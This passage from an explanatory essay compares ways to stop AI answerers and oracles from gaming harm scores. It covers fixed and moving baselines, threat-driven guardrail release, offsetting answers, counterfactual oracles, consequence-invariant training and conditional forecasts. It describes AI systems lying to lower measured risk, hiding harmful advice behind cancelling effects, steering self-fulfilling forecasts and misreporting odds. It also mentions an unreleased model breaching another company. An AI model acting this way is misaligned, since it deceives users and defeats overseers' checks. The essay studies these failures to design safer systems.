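| Developer 2's model | 4.5% | 0.42 | 0.84 |
| Developer 3's model | 6.5% | 0.39 | 1.23 |
| Developer 4's model | 9% | 0.35 | 1.58 |
| Developer 5's model | 12% | 0.32 | 1.90 |

With a threshold of ln 2 (0.69) and a moving baseline, every model passes, although the success rate ends up six times as high. With the baseline fixed at the tools of 2021, only the first model passes. Small increases also add up when one answerer gives many slightly harmful answers, but a single developer can at least set a limit for its own system, while here nobody is responsible for the total.

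Suppose two companies each have an unreleased model that would raise the success rate from 2% to 12%, and each expects the other to release. Without waiting for the other, each can calculate that its own release adds nothing. Turner suspected that something like the Shapley value, a formula from game theory, might be a better way to assign responsibility. It averages how much each participant adds over every order in which the participants could join. Each company would then be responsible for five of the ten percentage points, so together they would account for the whole increase instead of none of it.

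OpenAI's approach combines a fixed baseline with a moving one. According to *OpenAI says it may adjust its safety requirements* (2025), the company may change its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI says it would first confirm that the risks had changed, and would publicly acknowledge the adjustment. It would check that the change didn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and would keep its safeguards at "a level more protective". Fortune (2025) reported that this provision drew criticism.

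The baseline for the check on overall risk moves, because the check compares OpenAI's change with a world that already contains the competitor's system. The threshold for dangerous biological help would still use 2021 as its baseline, but the safeguards for a model that crosses it could depend on what competitors had done.

The policy may change. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) still described the Preparedness Framework as the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks. By August, it was rewriting the framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). This came after one of OpenAI's unreleased models breached the AI company Hugging Face and OpenAI found that another might have reached a critical level of cyber capability.

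There is a good argument for a moving baseline. If anyone can download a model that gives novices a 12% success rate, and nobody can recall it, withholding an equally capable model doesn't return novices to the 2% rate of 2021. A fixed baseline would even block a weaker model with a 5% success rate because it scores 0.95 against the 2021 rate, even though it adds nothing to what novices can already do.

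However, the moving baseline gives the right result only if the first model stays available. If its developer could still withdraw it or add safeguards, a second release would make the first one harder to undo. Before the second release, the first developer could return the success rate to 2% by withdrawing its model, but afterward neither developer could do this alone. A comparison that covers only the day of the second release would miss this effect.

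A fixed baseline is better for measuring how much risk AI has added in total, and a moving baseline is better for estimating what one more release would change. A developer that uses only the moving baseline can pass every test while the total risk keeps rising.

### When the asker threatens something worse

Earlier answers can make silence more dangerous, as when the hospital dismissed its specialists. An asker can also deliberately make silence seem more dangerous.

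Suppose a man asks for help breaking into his former partner's private messages. The harm event is serious injury to her, which has a predicted probability of 1% if the answerer refuses and 5% if it helps. Helping scores 1.65, and the guardrail withholds the answer. The man then writes that he will attack her tonight if he doesn't get the help. If this threat raises the predicted risk after a refusal to 20%, helping scores zero, and the guardrail releases the answer.

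The score can stay below a threshold of ln 2 even if the predictor assigns only a 10% probability to the threat being genuine. The risk after a refusal is then 0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 20% = 2.9%, which gives a score of 0.57.

Threats are easy to write, and a system that gives in to them encourages more. Suppose 1,000 people want this kind of help, and ten of them would make the threat and mean it. If the system always refuses, about 12 people get hurt (990 × 1% + 10 × 20%). If it gives in to threats, all 1,000 askers may learn to make them, in which case 50 people get hurt. Bengio and colleagues' comparison for a single answer would not include this effect, because it changes only that answer. To measure the harm of giving in, designers have to compare a rule of always refusing with a rule of giving in to threats.

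Designers could also solve this by measuring direct harm, calculating the risk after a refusal as if the man did not carry out his threat, just as Richens and colleagues leave out Eve's theft. The risk would stay at 1%, helping would score 1.65, and he would gain nothing from the threat.

But designers can't ignore everything an asker might do after a refusal. If someone writes that they may hurt themselves tonight, that risk is a reason to help them. The parent of the poisoned toddler also describes what will happen without an answer, and the danger to the child is the same whatever rule the system follows. The man's threat is different because he makes it to get the answer, and he would have much less reason to make it if he knew the system never gave in. A predictor that estimates only the probability of injury after a refusal can't distinguish these cases.

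## Ways to remove the incentives, and what each costs

Answer F, the drug that stops working in autumn, scores higher than answer A because a program that gives it earns the whole reward in spring and then avoids the penalty when the patients die. Designers can change the score to remove this advantage, or train the answerer so that its reward doesn't depend on the effects of its answers. Every remedy requires them to know something in advance, and most make the system less useful.

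### Rewarding benefits that last

Vika proposes rewarding an agent only while its task stays solved. In the conveyor-belt test, the agent would earn points at every step on which the vase is safe, instead of 50 points once, so it would stop earning points if it put the vase back on the belt.

In the outbreak, suppose the designers count the extra survivors compared with silence, once after spring and again after autumn. They pay one point per extra survivor on each date and subtract a deviation penalty on the same numbers, with weight β:

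A: (160 + 156)(1 − β) = 316(1 − β)

F: (160 + 0)(1 − β) = 160(1 − β)

With β at 0.5, A now scores 158, up from 2 when the program was rewarded for spring alone but penalized on both dates. F still scores 80. A scores higher than F at any β below 1. Above 1, both scores are negative and the program gives no answer, so the reward has to outweigh the penalty.

The penalty is there for effects outside the task, even though it also applies to the survivors that the scheme rewards. An agent that goes shopping earns its reward for reaching the shop whether or not it leaves the front door open, so it can lower its penalty by closing the door and lose little reward. With the inaction baseline, this scheme discourages the agent from undoing its benefits and still encourages it to repair side effects. It also rewards the answerer for telling the hospital to lower a dangerous dose, because 236 more patients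 then live.

The designers have to know how long a benefit should last, and someone has to keep counting until then. A drug that failed just after the last count would score the same as A. Counting for longer catches more of these drugs, but it also delays the scores for any program that learns from them.

They also have to decide what counts as solving the task. In the repair example, if they count only injuries, the lie that replacing the switch is a crime still scores best. If they count people who finish the repair unhurt, the true warning scores 90 per 100 askers, silence 70 and the lie 12, so a program that selects by this score gives the warning. A veto that blocks only answers scoring no higher than silence would still allow the warning combined with the charcoal advice, which leaves 72 people unhurt with a new switch. This count would also be wrong for a man who had asked the AI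 to talk him out of the job.

### Restarting the baseline after each success

If the designers can't change the reward, Vika suggests restarting the inaction baseline whenever the agent earns a reward. The new baseline is a world in which the agent does nothing from then on. Once the agent has earned its 50 points for rescuing the vase, the baseline includes the rescued vase, so putting it back on the belt counts as a deviation.

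Suppose the hospital reports at the end of spring that treatment A has worked. The baseline restarts with 960 survivors, 936 of whom would live through autumn. If the answerer then gives answer G, which tells the hospital to stop a medicine the survivors need, G causes 156 excess deaths that the ordinary inaction baseline would not have counted.

This method also gives the right result for the high dose. The hospital has no success to report between the dangerous dose and the correction, so the comparison is still with silence from the start. The correction therefore lowers the excess from 80 deaths to zero, a reduction that the stepwise baseline did not count.

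But restarting the baseline doesn't stop F, because its offsetting happens within a single answer. A forecast up to autumn, made when the hospital asks its question, shows a deviation of 156 for A and none for F. If the hospital then reports a success in spring, the new baseline already includes a drug that is about to fail, so no later score includes the 180 autumn deaths.

A restart also removes the incentive to repair earlier damage. If a treatment harms the patients' kidneys, the harm becomes part of the baseline as soon as the hospital reports success, and the answerer gains nothing by explaining how to treat it.

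How often the baseline restarts therefore depends on what counts as a success. If users reward every answer with a click, it restarts at every turn and becomes the stepwise baseline, while the ordinary inaction baseline remains in place if nobody reports a success. The repair example has only one question and no earlier success, so the lie still scores as well as it did before.

Another of Vika's options is to calculate a single penalty at the start by comparing a forecast of everything the agent will do with a forecast of inaction. This requires a complete model of the agent's surroundings, whereas forecasting inaction only requires predicting what happens when the agent does nothing. An answerer's model would have to include every question the hospital will ask.

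### Judging parts and causal paths separately

Designers can stop one effect from cancelling another by scoring them separately, most simply by deleting one part of the answer at a time. The answer with both the true warning and the charcoal advice leaves a risk of 28%, and deleting the charcoal advice lowers it to 10%. The advice therefore scores 1.25 in log-odds, and a guardrail with a threshold of ln 2 (0.69) withholds it, although the combined answer passes when the guardrail compares it with silence.

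This test fails if two parts do the same damage. If the answer recommends the charcoal grill twice, deleting either sentence alone changes nothing. To catch this, the designers would have to test combinations of sentences, and a ten-sentence answer has 1,023 combinations. The test also gives no reason to remove the lie, since deleting it raises the risk of injury.

The designers would have to separate F's causal paths. They can't split F into parts, because the same drug saves patients in spring but not in autumn. Richens and colleagues use their basic formula for simple cases with a single outcome and say some more complicated situations need a path-dependent measure.

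For F, one path leads from the drug to survival in spring, and another from the drug's failure to death in autumn. If the designers keep the first path, 960 patients are alive when autumn begins. Removing the second path then reduces autumn deaths from 180 to 24, so that path accounts for 156 deaths. The same calculation for A gives 24 autumn deaths either way, so A scores zero. Unlike a plain count of autumn deaths, this score doesn't penalize A for keeping more people alive.

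However, nobody can observe patients whom F saved in spring and whose drug then kept working. The designers could use A's patients as a substitute, but only if the two drugs save similar people. The designers need a causal model of the disease before they can score the answer, and a mistake in the model could block a good treatment.

### Scoring only the answers that nobody reads

Under these remedies, the program still gains by changing the world, and the designers have to find every harmful change it could gain from. In *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017) try to remove the gain itself. They assume a worst case in which the answerer is arbitrarily intelligent and at least one of its possible answers would lead people to release it from their control.

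Their *counterfactual oracle* answers questions about a quantity X that someone can measure later, such as the number of patients who die by the end of autumn. It works as follows:

1. The oracle produces its answer, o.
2. A random device decides, with a small probability, to erase the answer.
3. After an erasure, nobody ever reads the answer. An automatic system keeps a record of it, waits for the true value of X and rewards the oracle for accuracy.
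4. Without an erasure, the oracle gets a reward of zero and shuts down. Only then do people read the answer.

The reward is therefore

R = I · S(X, o)

where I is 1 after an erasure and 0 otherwise. S is a *proper scoring rule*, meaning that the oracle gets the best average score by reporting the value it really expects. One such rule is −(X − o)². The oracle does best by reporting the value of X that it expects if nobody reads the answer. It can't raise its score by influencing people, because it is only scored when its answer reaches nobody.

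If the hospital asks how many patients will die, the oracle answers 220, the number of deaths under the no-answer baseline, even if reading that number would make the hospital act and save many of them. The erasures also serve as a randomized trial, because each one shows what happens when a question gets no answer.

Advice is harder to get from such an oracle. Armstrong and O'Rourke point out that asking whether a medical treatment will work gives a useful answer only if people test the treatment after an erasure. Suppose the hospital asks how many patients would be alive after autumn with each drug. The oracle has no reason to favour F, so it answers 936 for A and 780 for F, and the hospital chooses A. But if the device erases the answer about F, the hospital has to give patients F without seeing the prediction, so that the system can score it, and 180 of them die in autumn. If the hospital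 asks only about spring, the oracle gives the same number for both drugs.

In the repair example, the oracle puts the man's risk of injury at 30%. It gains nothing by lying about the law, but it also has no reason to tell him that the wires are live, so someone has to think to ask what his risk would be with the power off at the main board.

Armstrong and O'Rourke tested the design with a small neural network that predicted the profits of 26 fictional companies. If nobody saw the forecast, profits ranged from 0 to 25. If people saw it, a company made 70% of its original profit plus 60% of the forecast, so a company that would have made 6 made 7.8 after a forecast of 6. The network's error fell to zero on forecasts nobody saw, but not on those people read. A forecast of 10.5 would have come true for that company, since 0.7 × 6 + 0.6 × 10.5 = 10.5, but the design gave the network no incentive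 to find it.

The oracle also learns only from questions whose answers are erased. If the device erases one answer in 100, users have to ask about 100 questions for each one the oracle learns from. Rubi and Johannes note in *Underspecification of Oracle AI* that this kind of training can be expensive and slow.

### When other answers fill the gap

Erasing one answer doesn't help if people can get the same information elsewhere. Armstrong and O'Rourke warn against putting the same question to a second oracle after an erasure. If the first oracle predicts that this will happen, it will base its answer on a world in which people read the second oracle's answer. Rubi and Johannes think users would probably ask again anyway, perhaps in different words.

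They also describe what could happen if OpenAI and DeepMind each had a counterfactual oracle and asked it about semiconductor prices. Each oracle would predict as if nobody would read its own forecast, while knowing that people would read the other's. Their forecasts would agree only on a price that comes true when people read the forecast.

For example, suppose investors in the company with a profit of 6 react to whichever forecast is left after an erasure. If the second oracle predicts 6, the first predicts 7.8. The second then predicts 8.88, the first 9.53, and so on up to 10.5. Neither oracle tries to influence investors, but together they reach the self-fulfilling forecast that one oracle alone would have avoided.

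Developers could share one random draw, so that an erasure removes every oracle's answer to a question at once. But rival companies would have to cooperate, and their users would sometimes get no forecast from anyone. Developers could instead have each oracle predict as if all its later answers will be erased too. Its predictions would then describe a very unusual world, in which people keep asking and never get a reply. Rubi and Johannes conclude that preventing these interactions requires predictions about a world in which oracles can't exist, and that nobody knows how to train for this. That world would also differ so much from the real one that many of the predictions would be useless.

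Heitzig (2026), in *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles via Lattice Theory*, objects to the counterfactual question of what would happen if nobody read the answer. Someone who has read the answer isn't in that world, so if the outcome depends on what the reader believes, the answer describes the wrong world.

The objection matters less for warnings. A hospital told that 220 patients will die if nothing changes can use that number to decide whether to act. The objection matters more when someone asks how likely her new company is to succeed, because her investors will also read the answer, and she wants to know the odds with their reaction included.

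### Training without regard to consequences

In the proposal by Bengio and colleagues, people read every answer that passes the veto, but no part of training may favour a predictor because of what its answers cause. This rule also applies when developers choose between saved versions of the predictor. They train it on a fixed set of data. If they later observe what an answer led to, they can add the observation to the data for a future training run, as one more fact for the predictor to explain.

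The predictor can learn that F leads to 180 deaths in autumn, but training must not favour a version of the predictor because its answers lead to fewer deaths. Even a well-meant preference would give the predictor a reason to steer events.

Bengio and colleagues also state the rule formally, as *consequence-invariance*. The definition uses relabellings of future events that leave the past unchanged and only swap possibilities that were equally likely beforehand. Training is consequence-invariant if it treats a predictor and its relabelled version alike. A training rule that favoured one of two equally likely futures would fail, because relabelling would reverse which predictor it favoured.

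In an example from Bengio and colleagues, a number goes up or down by one at each step, and a predictor forecasts the chance that it will go up. Any forecast between 25% and 75% comes true once announced, so the predictor could steer the number. Because up and down are mirror images, a consequence-invariant predictor that pushes the number up at 3 must push it down equally hard at −3, and it can't push either way at 0. It therefore can't steer the number towards 5 from every starting point, though it could still steer it towards 0, which is its own mirror image. How much protection the rule gives in practice depends on how many such symmetries there are, which Bengio and colleagues don't analyse.

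The predictor is involved in decisions about harm only when the guardrail queries it for forecasts, which removes the incentive to invent the lie in the repair example. If the man asks whether replacing the switch is a crime, the predictor should give that a very low probability. But if the guardrail is checking a chatbot's answers, the chatbot's lie still passes because it lowers the risk of injury. F also passes, since total deaths are the same as with silence. Having the predictor check each statement would catch the lie but not a misleading omission.

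Removing the incentive doesn't guarantee a safe predictor, because training could produce a dangerous one by accident. Bengio and colleagues group predictors by how far they are from the ideal one, and derive the bound

P(dangerous predictor) ≤ C · R

R is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any group before training, and C is the most that training can multiply this share within a group. If one predictor in a million is dangerous and training makes dangerous ones at most 100 times as common, the probability that training produces a dangerous predictor is at most one in 10,000. Bengio and colleagues argue that both numbers should be small, but nobody can calculate them directly. Tests could show that R is too large but couldn't prove that it is small.

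Rubi and Johannes also think an oracle that ignores its own influence would be ideal for safety but is unlikely to arise by default, and they know of no training method that would make it more likely. Bengio and colleagues propose one that would update the predictor's beliefs in response to errors about the past, but not errors about future consequences. They haven't yet shown that this satisfies the formal rule, and they admit that the rule is hard to test from a system's behaviour.

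Consequence-invariant training could make chatbots much less useful, because it rules out rewarding an answer for its effect on the reader. Developers usually improve chatbots this way, by rewarding answers that people rate highly.

### A filter also selects

Even if nothing in training favours offsetting, a filter can make it more common. Suppose a program drafts 100 answers to a risky question and the veto rejects 95. Four of the remaining five pass because they are harmless. The fifth passes because it combines harmful advice with something that cancels the harm in the total, as the lie does for the charcoal advice. The filter has raised the share of offsetting answers from 1% of drafts to 20% of released answers.

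A veto is a mild form of selection. It can multiply the share of offsetting answers by at most one divided by the pass rate, which here is 1/0.05, or 20. If half of the drafts passed, including the same offsetting one, only 2% of released answers would offset. Among vetoes, strict ones on dangerous topics therefore cause the most offsetting. Picking the best of many drafts can be worse. Suppose each draft has a 1% chance of offsetting, and offsetting drafts get the best scores. A program that picks the best of 100 independent drafts then returns an offsetting one whenever there is at least one among them, which happens about 63% of the time.

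The designers can weaken the effect by limiting how often the program may try again before it returns a fallback message:

| Drafts allowed | Askers who get an answer | Askers who get an offsetting answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 1% |
| 5 | 23% | 4.5% |
| 20 | 64% | 13% |
| No limit | 100% | 20% |

In every row, a fifth of the released answers offset, so the limit doesn't change that share. It only reduces the number of people who receive such an answer, by giving many askers no answer. Having people check the released answers would do more, especially on topics where few drafts pass.

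The effect grows if developers then train the drafting program on the answers that passed, because a fifth of its training examples would demonstrate offsetting. This training would also break the rule of Bengio and colleagues if the drafting program were the predictor, because the veto filtered those examples by their predicted consequences.

### Answers that come true when announced

An oracle can also end up selecting answers by their consequences again when several answers are equally honest. In Heitzig's example, a founder asks how likely her startup is to succeed. Her investors will read the answer, and it will affect how much they invest and how hard everyone works. An answer of 10% would make the chance 10%, and an answer of 90% would make it 90%. An answer of 80% would also come true, but only precariously.

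If the program around the predictor picks the answer with the lowest predicted probability of harm, as Bengio and colleagues allow, its choice of forecast also determines the founder's future. If the harm event is "the company fails", the program announces 90%. If the harm event is "investors lose a lot of money", it may announce 10%, because hardly anyone will then invest. The 10% forecast prevents harm by discouraging people, as the lie about the switch does, though the forecast comes true.

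Bengio and colleagues accept this because the program follows explicit rules that people can audit, so the choice isn't hidden in the predictor. Rubi and Johannes are more worried. They note that people would want an oracle to choose the answer that is better for humanity, but this raises the same question about an AI's goals that people hoped to avoid by using an oracle. Ignoring harm doesn't make the choice neutral. A system that chose answers only for accuracy would avoid answering 80%, because that answer makes the outcome harder to predict, but it would still have to choose between 10% and 90%.

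Heitzig proposes to remove the choice by having the oracle report a set of probabilities. The oracle first estimates what would happen if it declined to answer. It then adds the probability that would result from each answer the set allows, and repeats this until no new probabilities appear. The Knaster-Tarski theorem guarantees that a smallest such set exists. If the answer has no effect on the outcome, the set contains only the ordinary forecast.

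Suppose the startup has a 40% chance if the oracle declines to answer. This is below the precarious 80%, so the forecast would settle at 10% if people kept asking for updates. Suppose also that the oracle has to report an unbroken range, and that any reaction to a range is one that some single number in it would also cause. Heitzig's rule then gives "between 10% and 40%". A second version, which includes every self-fulfilling answer, gives "between 10% and 90%".

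Neither version lets the system choose a favourite outcome, but the narrower range may discourage the founder's investors, and the wider one gives her very little information. The oracle also has to predict how people would react to many answers it never gives, and Heitzig leaves open how to estimate these reactions.

*Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) instead changes the question the forecaster answers. In its example, policymakers introduce social distancing if a forecast puts the probability of many Covid-19 cases above one half, and distancing keeps cases low. No single forecast can then be right, because a high one prevents the cases and a low one allows them. But the forecaster can give a *conditional forecast*, that there will be many cases without distancing and few with it, which stays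 true whatever the policymakers decide after reading it.

Giving a separate forecast for each action works if the forecast affects the outcome only through the actions it lists, and no hidden factor influences both the action and the outcome. For example, giving a founder a forecast for each level of investment isn't enough if the forecast also changes how hard she works.

Conditional forecasts suit both running examples. The hospital learns that 936 patients will be alive after autumn with A and 780 with F. The man learns that his risk is 30% if he turns off only the wall switch and 10% if he also cuts the power at the main board. Both can then choose for themselves, as long as someone has included the right options and the right period.

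Boeken and colleagues show that ordinary scoring rules can fail to reward honesty even for conditional forecasts. Suppose one treatment cures 60% of patients and another cures 10%. Under squared-error scoring, an honest forecast has an expected error of 0.24 for the first treatment and 0.09 for the second, because the second outcome is easier to predict. A forecaster can therefore lower its expected error by claiming that the first treatment cures only 5%, so that the hospital chooses the second. Nobody finds out that the claim was false, because the hospital doesn't use the first treatment.

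Boeken and colleagues offer two solutions. One makes the forecaster's score depend partly on how well the decision turns out, so that the forecaster again benefits from good outcomes. The other scores the forecast by an estimate of how far it is from the true probabilities, so that the forecaster gains nothing by steering people towards predictable outcomes. For two independent patients with outcomes y₁ and y₂ (1 for a cure and 0 otherwise) and a forecast q, the product (q − y₁)(q − y₂) is on average the squared error in the probability, so an honest forecast has an average error of zero for both treatments.

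The last table compares the remedies. "Uncorrected harm" refers to cases like the high dose, where the answerer needs a reason to send a second instruction.

| Remedy | Undoing benefits | Uncorrected harm | Pre-emption by a lie | Lost usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward for lasting benefits, with the inaction baseline | Stops F if the counting lasts long enough | Rewards the correction | Stops the lie if a safe, finished repair counts | Program learns slowly |
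| Baseline restarted after each success | Stops G but not F | Rewards the correction until the next success | No effect | Little |
| Separate scores for parts and paths | Path scores catch F, but scores for parts don't | Depends on the baseline | Catches the charcoal advice but not the lie | Errors in the causal model can block good answers |
| Counterfactual oracle | No incentive to favour F | No incentive to correct | No incentive to lie | Only measurable forecasts, some of them erased |
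| Consequence-invariant training with a veto | No incentive to favour F, but F passes the veto | No incentive to correct, but a correction passes the veto | No incentive to lie, but another system's lie passes the veto | No training on users' ratings |
| Limit on the number of drafts | Fewer people get an offsetting answer | No effect | Fewer people get a lie that hides other harm | Many askers get only a fallback message |
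| Set-valued answers | No effect on F | No effect | System can't choose a discouraging forecast, but the range may still discourage | Vague answers |
| Conditional forecasts | Show that F fails if they cover autumn | Show the benefit of a correction if someone lists it | Leave the decision to the asker | Someone has to list the options |
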